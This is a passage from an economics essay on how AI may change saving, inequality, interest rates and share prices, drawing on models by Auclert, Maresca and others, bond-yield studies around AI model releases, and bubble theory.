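| Ageing and population | −1.55 | −1.90 | −3.66 | −0.72 |
| Slower productivity growth | −1.25 | −1.71 | −1.90 | −1.44 |
| Foreign demand for assets | −0.71 | – | – | −0.36 |
| Government debt | +0.16 | +0.86 | +2.11 | +0.29 |
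| Social Security | +0.54 | +1.27 | – | – |
| Profits and the labour share | +1.48 | – | −0.96 | −0.60 |

Estimates of how much inequality has lowered interest rates range from half a percentage point to one point. In the figures from Auclert and colleagues, inequality accounts for about a fifth of the total downward pressure in the first four rows, so it is a real cause but not the main one. Their figure for government debt is small partly because they start in 1950, when the United States still had large debts from the Second World War.

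The last row matters most for AI because, if AI replaces workers, the first effect is to move income from wages to profits. Auclert and colleagues find that this kind of shift raised interest rates by about 1.5 percentage points. Their inequality measure instead covers how income is split among households, mainly earners of working age.

The reason is that when companies can expect to earn more every year, their shares are worth more, and investors have to be willing to hold the extra value. If they are not, share prices must settle at a level that offers a higher return. Households in the model build up their wealth out of wages, so a lower labour share leaves them wanting fewer assets. Eggertsson and Peruffo and their co-authors find the opposite effect mainly because they do not count the market value of future profits as part of the supply of assets.

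Auclert and colleagues seem right to count the rise in the value of shares, since that is much of what people mean by growing wealth. But their model describes the richest owners poorly, because everyone in it starts life with nothing, inherits nothing and saves out of pay. A founder whose fortune came from shares and who plans to leave most of it to her children does not fit the model at all. Auclert and colleagues expect that adding inheritance would make the effects of inequality larger and longer-lasting.

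Rachel, who also co-wrote *Uneven Growth*, studies the advanced economies together and tracks the safe rate, the return on assets such as government bonds. In his model, that rate falls from about 5% in 1970 to about 0.6% today (plausibly 0% to 1.2%) and roughly zero in the long run. Slower growth and ageing are the main causes. A higher premium for bearing risk also lowered the safe rate almost one for one. He does not model inequality, but cites other studies suggesting that it lowered the rate by about 1 percentage point over the past 30 years. Since his model produces the whole 5-point fall without inequality, he may be attributing too much to the other causes.

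Both papers project further downward pressure on interest rates, but not from inequality alone. Rachel projects a small, gentle decline if nothing new happens, though he thinks an AI-driven growth boom could raise the rate instead. Auclert and colleagues calculate that growing demand for assets, mostly from ageing, would lower returns by about 1.2 percentage points by 2100 if the supply of assets did not change. But on current policies, ageing would also push up pension and health spending and add around 500% of GDP to government debt. Interest rates would then rise until the government closed the gap. They estimate that the government could stabilise its debt at about 250% of GDP without paying higher rates than today, but only by permanently improving its budget balance by at least 10% of GDP. By comparison, AI's effect on the saving of the rich is a fairly small part of the outlook.

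Their work also suggests that the effect is slow. American incomes began to grow more unequal in the 1970s, but the extra demand for assets became large only in the 1990s, when the high earners reached middle age and had built up their wealth. Inequality among young earners has been fairly stable since the early 2000s, yet its effect on asset demand is still growing. AI's owners may add to demand sooner, since many are already rich and middle-aged. Still, their savings would take years to accumulate, while a stock-market boom can begin and end within two or three.

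### A worked example

Suppose AI moves 5% of national income from people who save 10% of it to people who save 40%. Saving out of that income rises from 0.5% to 2% of national income. This increase of 1.5 percentage points is half the rise that Mian, Straub and Sufi found for the top 1%.

To turn this into an interest rate, we need to know how strongly returns respond when people want to hold more assets. Auclert and colleagues use the following relationship:

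change in the rate = −(extra assets wanted ÷ all assets) ÷ (*ε*ₛ + *ε*_d)

When the return rises by one percentage point, the supply of assets falls by *ε*ₛ percent and demand rises by *ε*_d percent. The estimates are 20.1 for *ε*ₛ and 7.6 for *ε*_d. With total assets at 637% of GDP, an increase in desired assets equal to 1% of GDP lowers the return by about 0.0057 percentage points.

They compare this with estimates of how much an extra 1% of GDP in government debt raises interest rates, which is the same calculation in reverse. Those estimates generally range from 0 to 0.04 points, and the Congressional Budget Office uses 0.02. The table treats national income as equal to GDP, which slightly overstates the effects. It also assumes that the economy grows by 2.1% a year, the long-run rate in Auclert and colleagues' model. This growth limits how large the extra wealth can become relative to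 income.

| Time since the shift | Extra wealth, % of GDP | Fall in the rate, Auclert and colleagues (0.0057) | Fall at the Budget Office's figure (0.02) | Fall at the highest estimates (0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 0.01 points | 0.03 points | 0.06 points |
| 10 years | 14 | 0.08 points | 0.27 points | 0.55 points |
| Long run | 71 | 0.41 points | 1.43 points | 2.86 points |

If debt has no effect on interest rates, as the lowest published estimate implies, extra saving would have none either. The bottom-right figure is too large to believe, since it exceeds the entire fall in American returns since the 1950s. Many of the high estimates measure effects over a few years, and the long-run response is probably weaker. A fall of around 0.4 points fits history better. Auclert and colleagues estimate that inequality lowered the rate by about 0.9 points when saving at the top rose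 by twice as much as in the example.

The 10% and 40% saving rates are also uncertain. Mian and colleagues found saving rates of 21% for the top tenth of households and 8% for the next 40%. At those rates, the shift would raise saving by only 0.65% of national income, and every figure in the table would shrink by more than half. At the rates Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes found for upper-middle households and the top 1%, a shift from the first group to the second would raise saving by 1.7% of national income.

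The example so far ignores the stock market wealth that the extra profits create. Suppose all of the 5% becomes profit, investors expect it to last, and they value shares at 20 times annual profit. That would add about 100% of GDP to the stock market's value. On Auclert and colleagues' figures, the interest rate would have to rise by 0.57 points for people to hold that much more, while the extra saving would lower it by only 0.41 points.

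Whether the rate rises depends on what the owners do with their gains. If they keep their shares, as Fagereng's wealthy Norwegians do, they provide the extra demand themselves, and nobody else has to be offered a higher return to buy the shares. The saving out of their new income would then lower rates by roughly the amount in the table. If they sell shares to pay for houses, yachts or charitable gifts, other people have to use their own savings to buy those shares, and interest rates could end up higher than before AI took over the work.

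## Does AI itself push interest rates up or down?

In the worked example, extra saving by AI's owners would lower interest rates by perhaps 0.4 percentage points, and only over decades. AI could also affect rates sooner in other ways. Company borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up, as does lower saving by people who expect AI to make them richer. But people who expect AI to take their jobs have more reason to save, which pushes rates down. Economists disagree about whether the upward or downward effects are stronger, and Caleb Maresca of New York University has written a model for each side.

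### Borrowing to build data centres

The five largest investors in AI data centres (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent about $200 billion on construction and equipment in 2024. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports projections that this spending will approach $1 trillion by 2027. Private investment in the United States totals about $5.5 trillion a year, so these companies would soon account for nearly a fifth of it.

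More borrowers competing for the same savings should raise the interest rate. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy in which AI improves while people live longer. Better AI raises all rates of return because firms want more capital, while longer lives lower them because people save more for retirement. Yango proves that these opposite effects do not depend on the exact form of people's preferences. The boost from AI is strongest at the start and then fades.

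However, total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housebuilding has shrunk while data centres have grown. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that a great new opportunity should raise total investment, but that this had not happened.

AI borrowing could still be pushing rates up. If savers supply a fixed amount of money, a new data centre has to displace other investment, and it does so by raising interest rates until, for example, a housebuilder drops a project. But the Federal Reserve was also keeping rates high to fight inflation, which would have depressed housebuilding with or without AI, so the flat total fits both explanations.

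### What faster growth should do

Most people prefer a steady standard of living to a lean year followed by a lavish one. Someone who expects a much higher income in ten years will therefore want to save less now, or to borrow. If nearly everyone expects this, there are too few lenders, and the real interest rate has to rise until people are content to spend only what the economy can spare today. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

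*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people discount the future simply because it is later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* is how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. (The formula from *Uneven Growth* uses *σ* with the opposite meaning.) When *σ* is high here, people don't much mind uneven spending, so a small rise in the rate is enough to stop them from borrowing.

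Economists usually choose a *σ* between 0.2 and 2. The table shows the real interest rate that the rule gives when *ρ* is 1%.

| Growth in consumption per year | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 3% | 7% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 61% | 31% | 16% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this rule to ask whether investors expect transformative AI. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Expecting extinction would also raise interest rates, because people don't save for years they don't expect to live to see. In the formula, an extra 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to *ρ*.

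Either expectation should therefore produce very high long-term real rates. In the data that Chow and his co-authors examined, real rates never went above 5%, and the US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI any time soon.

In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin said that the 30-year real interest rate had reached 2.75%. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below the level that 30% growth would bring. He added that investors could be expecting milder growth. Growth of 5% a year, for example, would exceed even that of the late 1990s, but he thought it would be hard to detect from interest rates.

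The rule also needs evidence that growth moves rates, but several studies, including one by Borio and colleagues, have found a weak or even negative link. Chow and colleagues think poor measurement is to blame. To calculate real rates, researchers need an estimate of expected inflation, and many base it on past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have given 3.7% for the United States, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the resulting real rate would have been a percentage point too low.

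Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and found that higher real rates did go with higher expected growth and with higher growth afterwards. Such bonds are new, so their American data begin in 1999 and cover only about two separate decades. The researchers also found similar results with survey forecasts from 89 countries.

### Why fast growth might not raise rates

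The simple rule assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. With uncertain growth, the formula gains a term:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ* − Var/(2*σ*²)

Var is the variance of consumption growth, which measures how far growth tends to stray from its average. People save more when the future is uncertain, because a dollar is worth much more to them in a bad year than in a good one. This effect is small in ordinary times. If *σ* is 1 and the standard deviation of growth is 2 percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by 0.02 points. At a standard deviation of 20 points, it lowers the rate by 2 points.

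Views about AI range from a modest productivity gain to the end of paid work, so the uncertainty could be large. Wachter and Wachter model investors who expect long-run growth of about 7% a year but consider it very risky. Under the simple rule with *σ* at 1, if growth rose from 2% to 7%, the real rate would rise by 5 points. In their model, the safe rate rises by only about half a point, and the equity premium (the extra return that shares offer over safe assets) rises by about 3 points.

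Another objection is that growth can take different forms. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) says that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss a related result by the economist Philip Trammell. If growth meant only more of the same goods, people would benefit less from each extra dollar as they got richer. But if AI brings new goods, such as a cure for a disease, a dollar may be worth as much to them in 2040 as it is now. People would then have good reason to save despite expecting to be rich, and rates need not rise.

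Something similar happens if people mostly care about how they live compared with their neighbours. If everyone's spending doubles at once, nobody feels richer, and nobody has a reason to borrow beforehand. Chow and colleagues regard this as an extreme case, because people presumably care at least a little about what they can buy.

None of these objections accounts for who receives the growth. Average income could rise very fast while most people's wages fall, and workers whose wages are falling would not behave like people who expect to be rich. Maresca's two models of such an economy give opposite results.

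### Maresca's two answers

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that transformative AI replaces all human workers when it arrives, and that their wages then go to whoever controls the AI. The amount of AI labour each household controls depends on the capital it owns on the day of arrival. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer that day gets 10% more AI labour. Nobody knows the date, so everyone wants to be as rich as possible beforehand.

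This race makes lending unattractive. A household with $1,000 can buy capital, which pays an ordinary return and also brings a larger share of the future wages from AI labour. If it lends the money to a neighbour who buys capital, the neighbour gets that larger share instead. The household will lend only if the interest makes up for the lost share, so the interest rate rises far above the ordinary return on capital.

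Maresca used two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. The one-year interest rate starts at 9.85% with Cotra's forecast and at 16.34% with the Metaculus forecast, which puts more weight on the next few years. Without the race for wealth, both rates would be about 3%. Thirty-year rates are just over 12% with either forecast, compared with 7.2% and 5.7%, respectively, without the race. If wealth matters even more for who controls AI, rates rise slightly more.

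All households in the model are identical, so they all save equally. After years of spending less, each holds the same share of wealth as if it hadn't tried to get ahead. At first they save about 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

The high rates also depend on the assumption that only capital, not bonds, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. In reality, someone with $1 million in government bonds would have more influence over AI than someone with no savings, since she could sell the bonds and buy shares. If bonds counted as much as capital, households would not give up any AI labour by lending, and the gap between the returns on capital and bonds would disappear. The race to save would then increase the stock of capital and push interest rates down.

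Maresca's 2026 paper allows households to differ. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, while the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. Bond yields, the returns investors earn by holding bonds, fall only modestly at every maturity, however fast businesses adopt AI. Maresca therefore advises against treating low long-term yields as a sign that investors don't expect transformative AI.

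The difference comes from the workers. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, a newsletter comparing the two papers, quotes Maresca's explanation that people who live on wages and can't buy risky assets save more in "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They put the money in safe assets, which lowers the return on those assets. Shareholders grow richer but do not set the price of safe bonds.

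Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". The second seems closer to reality, since many workers own few shares or none, and few economists would expect anyone to save 80% of their income. But the average worker has little spare money, so the model may overstate how far workers' saving can push rates down.

The second model only weakly supports the idea that low interest rates inflate AI share prices. Rates fall in the model because frightened workers save, whereas link 3 of the chain relies on saving by the rich. The workers' savings go into safe assets, and the expected return on shares rises to more than 20% a year. Investors who demand such a high return will pay less for any given stream of profits.

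### What bond yields do when new AI models come out

If investors think AI will change interest rates, bond yields should move when investors learn something new about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tests this using 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. It examines the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

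Yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted for at least six weeks. It usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside experts had already seen the model. Some experts had early access to several of the models.

Many other things moved bond yields in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how easily chance could produce such a drop. They repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. After an adjustment for the number of bonds tested, chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of the release. In the 30-day window, it would do so about 13% of the time, which most researchers would not count as significant. A second test, which shifted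 the yield data forwards and backwards in time, gave weaker results of 8% and 15%.

The evidence is stronger for releases that brought good news about the speed of AI progress, which Andrews and Farboodi measured using a Metaculus forecast of when general AI will arrive. For 17 of the releases, the forecast date moved closer and yields fell clearly. Falls this large would occur by chance 0.7% of the time over the short window and 4% over the long one. For the other 13, the date moved further away and yields showed no significant change.

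More than half of the releases came out in 2025, so many of the windows overlap, and the regression has to separate the effects of different releases. The results stay similar when any one release is left out. When two or three are left out, yields still fall around the good-news releases, but for some combinations the result is no longer statistically significant. The drop also remains after controlling for economic news, stock-market volatility and newspaper sentiment.

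PIMCO, a large manager of bond funds, found a similar pattern in the real interest rate that investors expect for the period five to ten years ahead, which excludes most short-term influences. This rate rose by about one percentage point overall from January 2023. It fell by a total of about one point on 43 days when a major model came out, so it rose by about two points on all the other days combined. PIMCO estimates that around half of the drop in long-term yields came from a lower term premium, the extra return that investors demand for locking their money away, and the other half from lower expected interest rates.

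### Why yields might fall on good news about AI

Under the Ramsey rule, falling yields could mean that investors expect lower growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in that case, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each release reduced the perceived yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or a world without scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to believe that impressive new models made investors so much gloomier about growth or so much less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi see these figures as a reason to look for other explanations.

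One of these explanations is Maresca's, that good news for AI may be bad news for the people who hold safe bonds. Another is the saving glut, in which rich households put much of their gains from AI into safe assets. Both require AI news to make shareholders richer. Yet around these releases, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly behaved as they did around random dates. This is only weak evidence against both, because share prices are so volatile that a real gain could easily go undetected.

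A follow-up study by Daniel Björkegren fits these two explanations better. Using an earlier version of the same method, he found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the company that made them can run, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that releases an open model gives away much of what it could sell with a closed one, so owners profit less and users gain more. If concentrated gains lower yields, one would expect yields to move this way.

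Yields could also fall because AI makes the US government a safer borrower. Faster growth would bring in more tax, while much of the government's spending would stay the same. But the cost of insuring US government debt against default changed little around the releases, apart from some unusual movements in the weeks before the good-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

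These studies would largely miss any effect of companies' borrowing on yields, because a model release mostly shows investors what AI can do. Investors learn about companies' borrowing and building plans from other events, especially earnings reports, which Andrews and Farboodi avoided because those reports also contain a lot of other financial news. If plans for new data centres push yields up, that effect would appear on other days, perhaps as part of the two-point rise in PIMCO's figures.

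The falls in yields also don't fit neatly with Caballero's revised model, in which rates rise during construction and fall later. The model could explain a fall in long-term yields, but around the good-news releases, yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities, which cover the years when construction should be keeping rates high.

### The argument over interest rates in 2026

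The dispute became political when officials cited AI as a reason to lower interest rates. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to make goods cheaper and so reduce inflation in the long run, which would let the Fed cut rates. Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im contrast his view with that of Janet Yellen, a former Treasury secretary, who emphasises that spending on AI may add to inflation first. Warsh partly agrees with her, as he expects AI construction to raise measured prices over the next year, according to Blockworks.

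Dudley (2026), in *AI Is No Excuse for the Fed to Cut Interest Rates*, doubts that most of the Fed's rate-setting committee would accept the case for acting early. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, accepts that AI could reduce production costs but rejects the argument for cutting now. Even if AI lowers inflation, it could also raise the natural rate, which would leave the Fed less room to cut than Warsh hopes.

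Nearly 60% of economists polled by the University of Chicago's Clark Center in February 2026 said that AI would probably have a negligible effect on the natural rate of interest, according to Robeco's *Divergent*.

### Why yields are high

Long-term real rates have risen by roughly 3.5 percentage points since the worst of the pandemic. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin attributed most of this to the Fed's fight against inflation, though he thought borrowing by AI companies was probably raising rates too. Rachel notes that the sharp increases may mean the natural rate is turning upwards after its long decline.

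The Congressional Budget Office's figure of a 0.02 percentage point rise in interest rates for each extra 1% of GDP in debt gives a rough idea of how much government debt and AI contribute. Federal debt held by the public has grown from about 79% of GDP in 2019 to about 100%, which would add around 0.4 percentage points.

For AI, suppose that spending by the five large companies climbs steadily from $200 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027. By the end of 2026, they would have spent about $800 billion more than at the 2024 level. That is about 2.5% of GDP, which at the same rate would add only 0.05 points. But investors look ahead, and if they expect $5 trillion of extra spending in total, the effect would be about 0.3 points. On these figures, AI borrowing accounts for less than a tenth of the rise since the pandemic. Even this may be too high, because the calculation assumes that data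 centres don't displace any other investment.

The energy shock that followed the war in Iran should matter less for long-term real rates. Higher energy prices raise inflation and the yields on ordinary bonds, but real rates already exclude expected inflation. An energy shock affects real rates mainly if the Fed keeps its own rate high for longer to stop the price rises from spreading. Horwich notes that central banks usually ignore energy shocks they expect to be temporary.

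### Is a saving glut visible now?

A saving glut should lower interest rates, but real rates in 2026 are the highest in two decades. American households' saving rate is also near a historic low, and Horwich finds no sign that people are saving more because they fear AI. McKay doubts that many households connect a richer economy with their own future income.

The household figure leaves out saving by companies, so the owners of AI could still be saving a lot that way. But the large cloud companies are spending much of that money on data centres, which makes it unavailable to other borrowers.

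Owners are also spending some of their gains. The S&P 500 rose by 80% between November 2022 and late July 2026. McKay estimates that households spend about 3 cents a year out of each extra dollar of share wealth, and thinks this adds between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption. His total may be too low, because at that rate the $10.7 trillion rise in share values in the second quarter of 2026 alone would add about $320 billion a year, or 1% of GDP. In the worked example, moving 5% of national income to richer owners raised saving by 1.5% of national income, so spending on this scale would cancel most of that increase.

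The best evidence for a saving glut is therefore the fall in yields around model releases, but saving by the rich is only one of several explanations for that fall. Any glut so far is too small to outweigh the forces keeping rates high, as Caballero's revised model predicts for the boom. A fall in real rates as construction slows would fit his model, but it would also fit an ordinary recession.

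## How savings raise AI share prices, and when the result is a bubble

Savings can raise share prices in two ways. Extra saving can lower the return investors accept on every asset, including shares. Investors can also put a larger part of their savings into shares, even if interest rates stay the same. Real interest rates in 2026 are the highest in two decades, so the second probably matters more for the current boom.

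### A lower required return

A simple formula links a share's price to its payouts:

*P* = *D*/(*r* − *g*)

*P* is the price, *D* is next year's payout, and *g* is the growth rate of payouts, which the formula assumes stays the same forever. *r* is the required return, the yearly return that investors require to hold the share. It equals the safe real interest rate plus the equity premium.

If payouts grow by 3% a year and investors require a 7% return, the price is 25 times the payout. If they come to accept 6%, the price rises by a third, to about 33 times the payout, even though nobody expects the company to earn more. The effect is larger for faster-growing companies, because more of their value comes from payouts far in the future.

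| Growth in payouts | Price at a 7% required return | Price at a 6% required return | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 times the payout | 20 times | 20% |
| 3% | 25 times | 33 times | 33% |
| 5% | 50 times | 100 times | 100% |

AI companies belong near the bottom of the table because investors expect most of their profits to come years from now. But in the earlier worked example, AI moved 5% of national income to richer owners, and this lowered interest rates by only about 0.4 points in the long run. At 3% growth, that would raise the price from 25 to about 28 times the payout, a gain of 11% over several decades.

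The 30-year real rate, however, has risen by just over one percentage point since the end of 2022. That alone would have cut the price of the 3%-growth share by more than a fifth. But the S&P 500 had risen by 80% by late July 2026, so investors must expect higher payouts or faster growth, or accept a smaller premium for risk.

Higher payouts can raise share prices without any extra saving. Greenwald and Ludvigson, in *Capital Share Risk*, find that the share of American corporate output that goes to owners as after-tax profit has more than doubled since the late 1980s, mainly because the labour share fell. Companies passed almost all of the increase on to shareholders. If AI lowers the labour share further, share prices should rise because payouts (*D*) rise, and a rise of that kind is not a bubble.

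### Richer shareholders and the equity premium

Suppose a business owner keeps 80% of her wealth in shares and an employee keeps 30%. If $100 of wealth moves from the employee to the owner, together they want to hold $50 more in shares, although neither has saved more. Prices rise until others are willing to sell to them. A buyer who pays more for the same payouts earns a lower return afterwards.

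Toda and Walsh (2017), in *The Equity Premium and the One Percent*, prove this result for an economy where people differ in their tolerance for risk or in their beliefs. It holds whatever the reason some people hold more shares. They then tested for the effect in American data. The top 1%'s share of income has trended upwards for decades, which makes simple comparisons with stock returns unreliable, so they used the difference between that income share with and without realised capital gains. When this difference rose by one percentage point, the return on stocks over the following year, minus the safe return, was about 3 to 5 percentage points lower.

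Toda and Walsh found that the link between higher top income shares and lower later stock returns held after they controlled for the price-dividend ratio. That control matters because realised gains, which raise top incomes, are largest after share prices have risen, and expensive shares tend to do worse afterwards whoever owns them. The link also held when they used changes in estate tax rates, which affect inequality but are less likely to respond to the stock market. In other countries, a one-point rise in the top 1%'s income share above its trend preceded returns about 2 points lower, and the link was stronger in economies that are relatively closed to foreign investors.

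But Campbell and colleagues (2016) found no relationship between the income of the rich and later returns. Toda and Walsh think this is because that study used the level of income instead of the share, and removed a straight-line trend. So Toda and Walsh's result may depend on choices that economists can reasonably disagree about. Even if it holds, returns can be lower in later years without a crash.

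### How far an inflow moves the market

When investors want to hold more or less stock, prices adjust until they are content with the shares that exist. Money does not accumulate in the stock market, because every purchase of a share is also a sale. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) studies the size of this price adjustment and proposes that the stock market is surprisingly "inelastic", meaning that investors sell few shares when prices rise.

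The reason is that many funds have rules about what they hold. In a simple example, one fund owns all the shares in the economy and must keep 80% of its assets in them, so it holds $80 of shares and $20 of bonds. A saver sells $1 of bonds she holds elsewhere and puts the money into the fund. The fund tries to buy 80 cents' worth of shares, but nobody else has any to sell. It ends up with the same shares and $21 in bonds and cash. For shares to make up 80% of its assets, their price must rise until they are worth $84. An inflow worth 1% of the fund has raised share prices by 5%, and the 80 cents meant for shares has added $4 to their value.

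Real investors are more flexible, but Gabaix and Koijen estimate much the same figure from American data for 1993 to 2018. They found times when one large group of investors, such as pension funds, bought or sold for reasons of its own, and measured how prices responded. Each dollar moved from bonds to shares added about $5 to the value of the market. In most standard models the effect is about 100 times smaller, because well-informed investors sell as soon as prices rise too far. Hedge funds are the obvious candidates to correct prices, but they own less than 5% of the market and tend to cut their holdings in bad times.

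The exact figure is less certain. In *Granular Instrumental Variables*, Hahn, He and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the original statistical method may fail, and they re-estimate the effect with a different one. With the same 12 groups of investors, they found about $5.1 for 1993 to 2018 and $4.5 for 1988 to 2025, but both estimates failed a test of the method's assumptions. With only six groups, the estimates passed the test and rose to about $9. The original method gave negative estimates for these six groups, which would mean that buying shares lowers their price.

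van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, raise a more basic objection. Suppose the Federal Reserve promises to hold an asset's price 1% higher for a year. The price jumps, and investors see no reason to sell, because they can still resell at the higher price tomorrow. A researcher would see a higher price and unchanged holdings, and conclude that investors hardly respond to prices. Yet the same investors would sell heavily in the week the support ended. If a price change lasts two years on average and investors can trade every day, the estimated response is only 1/730 of the true one. *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* contains a related criticism, that large purchases also change how risky shares are. In its model the error is far smaller, with the measured slope of demand at about 40% of the true one.

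This criticism does limited damage to the argument about AI shares, because van Binsbergen and his co-authors mostly dispute what the estimates reveal about investors. They accept that lasting purchases can have large effects, and calculate that a permanent purchase could plausibly raise the market's value by $2 or more for each dollar spent, even with no rules or frictions. Saving by rich households is a lasting inflow, so it could have effects of this kind.

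In the worked example, saving rose by 1.5% of national income, or about $480 billion a year. If half of that went into shares, the market's value would rise by about $0.5 trillion a year if each dollar invested added $2, $1.2 trillion if it added $5, and $2.2 trillion if it added $9. Household share wealth rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. New saving caused by AI is therefore too small to explain the boom, even with the $9 multiplier and a much larger shift in income than AI has yet produced. People moving their existing wealth into shares could have a large enough effect, but the cause would be optimism about AI rather than extra saving.

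The $5 figure also applies to money moving from bonds into shares generally. Investors who swap other shares for AI shares have a smaller effect, because shares are closer substitutes for each other than for bonds. Hahn and colleagues cite estimates of $0.30 to $1.20 per dollar for individual companies.

### What the shares cost in late 2026

Whether American shares look expensive depends on which of two common measures is used. The forward price-earnings ratio divides the price by the profits that analysts forecast for the next 12 months. It was 17.7 for the S&P 500 on 5 November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). That was the lowest since November 2023 and below the ten-year average of 19.1. Analysts had raised their profit forecasts by 34% during the year, while prices had risen by only 7%.

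The other measure is the Shiller CAPE, which divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. It was near 39 in early November, more than double its long-run average, according to *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), an article by The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted staff.

Both ratios use the same price, so dividing one by the other shows that analysts expect profits about 2.2 times the average of the past decade. Whether shares are cheap or expensive depends on whether companies earn those profits and sustain them. If profits were 30% below the forecasts, the forward ratio at today's prices would be 25. Part of the recent increase in profits comes from chip sales, which depend on continued data-centre construction.

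The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, also warns that current valuations rest on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies, and that circular financing, in which AI companies fund their own customers, makes it hard to judge how much demand there really is. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Yicai, summarises the Federal Reserve's stability report, which notes that the forward ratio has fallen over the past year but is still above its historical median. This fits with the figures above, because the ratio was also high over the last ten years. Its 15-year average is 17.6.

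The Fed also puts the equity premium near the bottom of its historical range. At a forward ratio of 17.7, companies are forecast to earn about 5.6% of their share price, which The Culled Criterion compares with a yield of 4.86% on ten-year government bonds. The gap of less than 0.8 points understates the reward for holding shares, because profits tend to rise with inflation and the payments on ordinary bonds do not. Compared with the 30-year real rate of 2.75% in March, the gap is nearly 3 points.

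Leger (2026), in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, argues that a high CAPE signals low long-run returns rather than an imminent crash. In the formula, a high price caused by a low *r* means that buyers will earn less from now on.

None of these figures covers AI companies alone. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seven largest technology companies, known as the Magnificent Seven, produced most of the S&P 500's gains in 2023 and 2024, so an average for the index can hide large differences between companies. The index also leaves out unlisted companies, whose value investors set only when they buy and sell stakes. Wang and Chen count highly valued private model developers among the parts of the industry that most resemble a bubble.

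### The part of the price that is a bubble

The formula for *P* assumes that a share is worth only its payouts. To see where a bubble could enter, start with someone who plans to hold a share for one year. She will receive a payout *D*₁ and then sell at a price *P*₁, so she will pay

*P*₀ = (*D*₁ + *P*₁)/(1 + *r*)

The person who buys from her makes the same calculation, so *P*₁ depends on *D*₂ and *P*₂. After *T* years of such sales,

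*P*₀ = *D*₁/(1 + *r*) + *D*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … + *D*ₜ/(1 + *r*)ᵀ + *P*ₜ/(1 + *r*)ᵀ

where *D*ₜ and *P*ₜ are the payout and price in year *T*. As *T* grows, the payouts add up to the fundamental value. The last term is what today's buyer pays for the chance to resell. Usually it shrinks to nothing, because discounting over many years outweighs the growth of the price. If it never does, the amount left over is a bubble in the strict sense.

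Such a bubble has to grow at the rate *r*, since it pays no income and investors require their return. Suppose a share has a fundamental value of $100 and sells for $120. At a 7% required return, the $20 bubble must grow to about $39 after ten years. If investors think the bubble has a 10% chance of vanishing each year, it must grow by about 19% a year for as long as it lasts, to make up for the risk.

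This growth makes most bubbles impossible if everyone is rational. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, a bubble that starts at 1% of yearly output and grows by 7% a year would equal the whole of yearly output after about 120 years. Soon after that, no generation of savers could afford it. The last possible buyers would refuse to buy because they could not resell, so the buyers before them would refuse too, and so on back to today.

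The argument fails if the interest rate is below the economy's growth rate, because the bubble then shrinks relative to income and each generation of savers can buy it from the one before. Jean Tirole set out this condition in 1985, in a model where young people save for old age by buying assets from the old. Low interest rates make a bubble possible but do not guarantee one. According to *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2026), Tirole also claimed that a bubble could be unavoidable when rates are low enough, and Pham and Toda showed in 2026 that this depends on where the economy starts.

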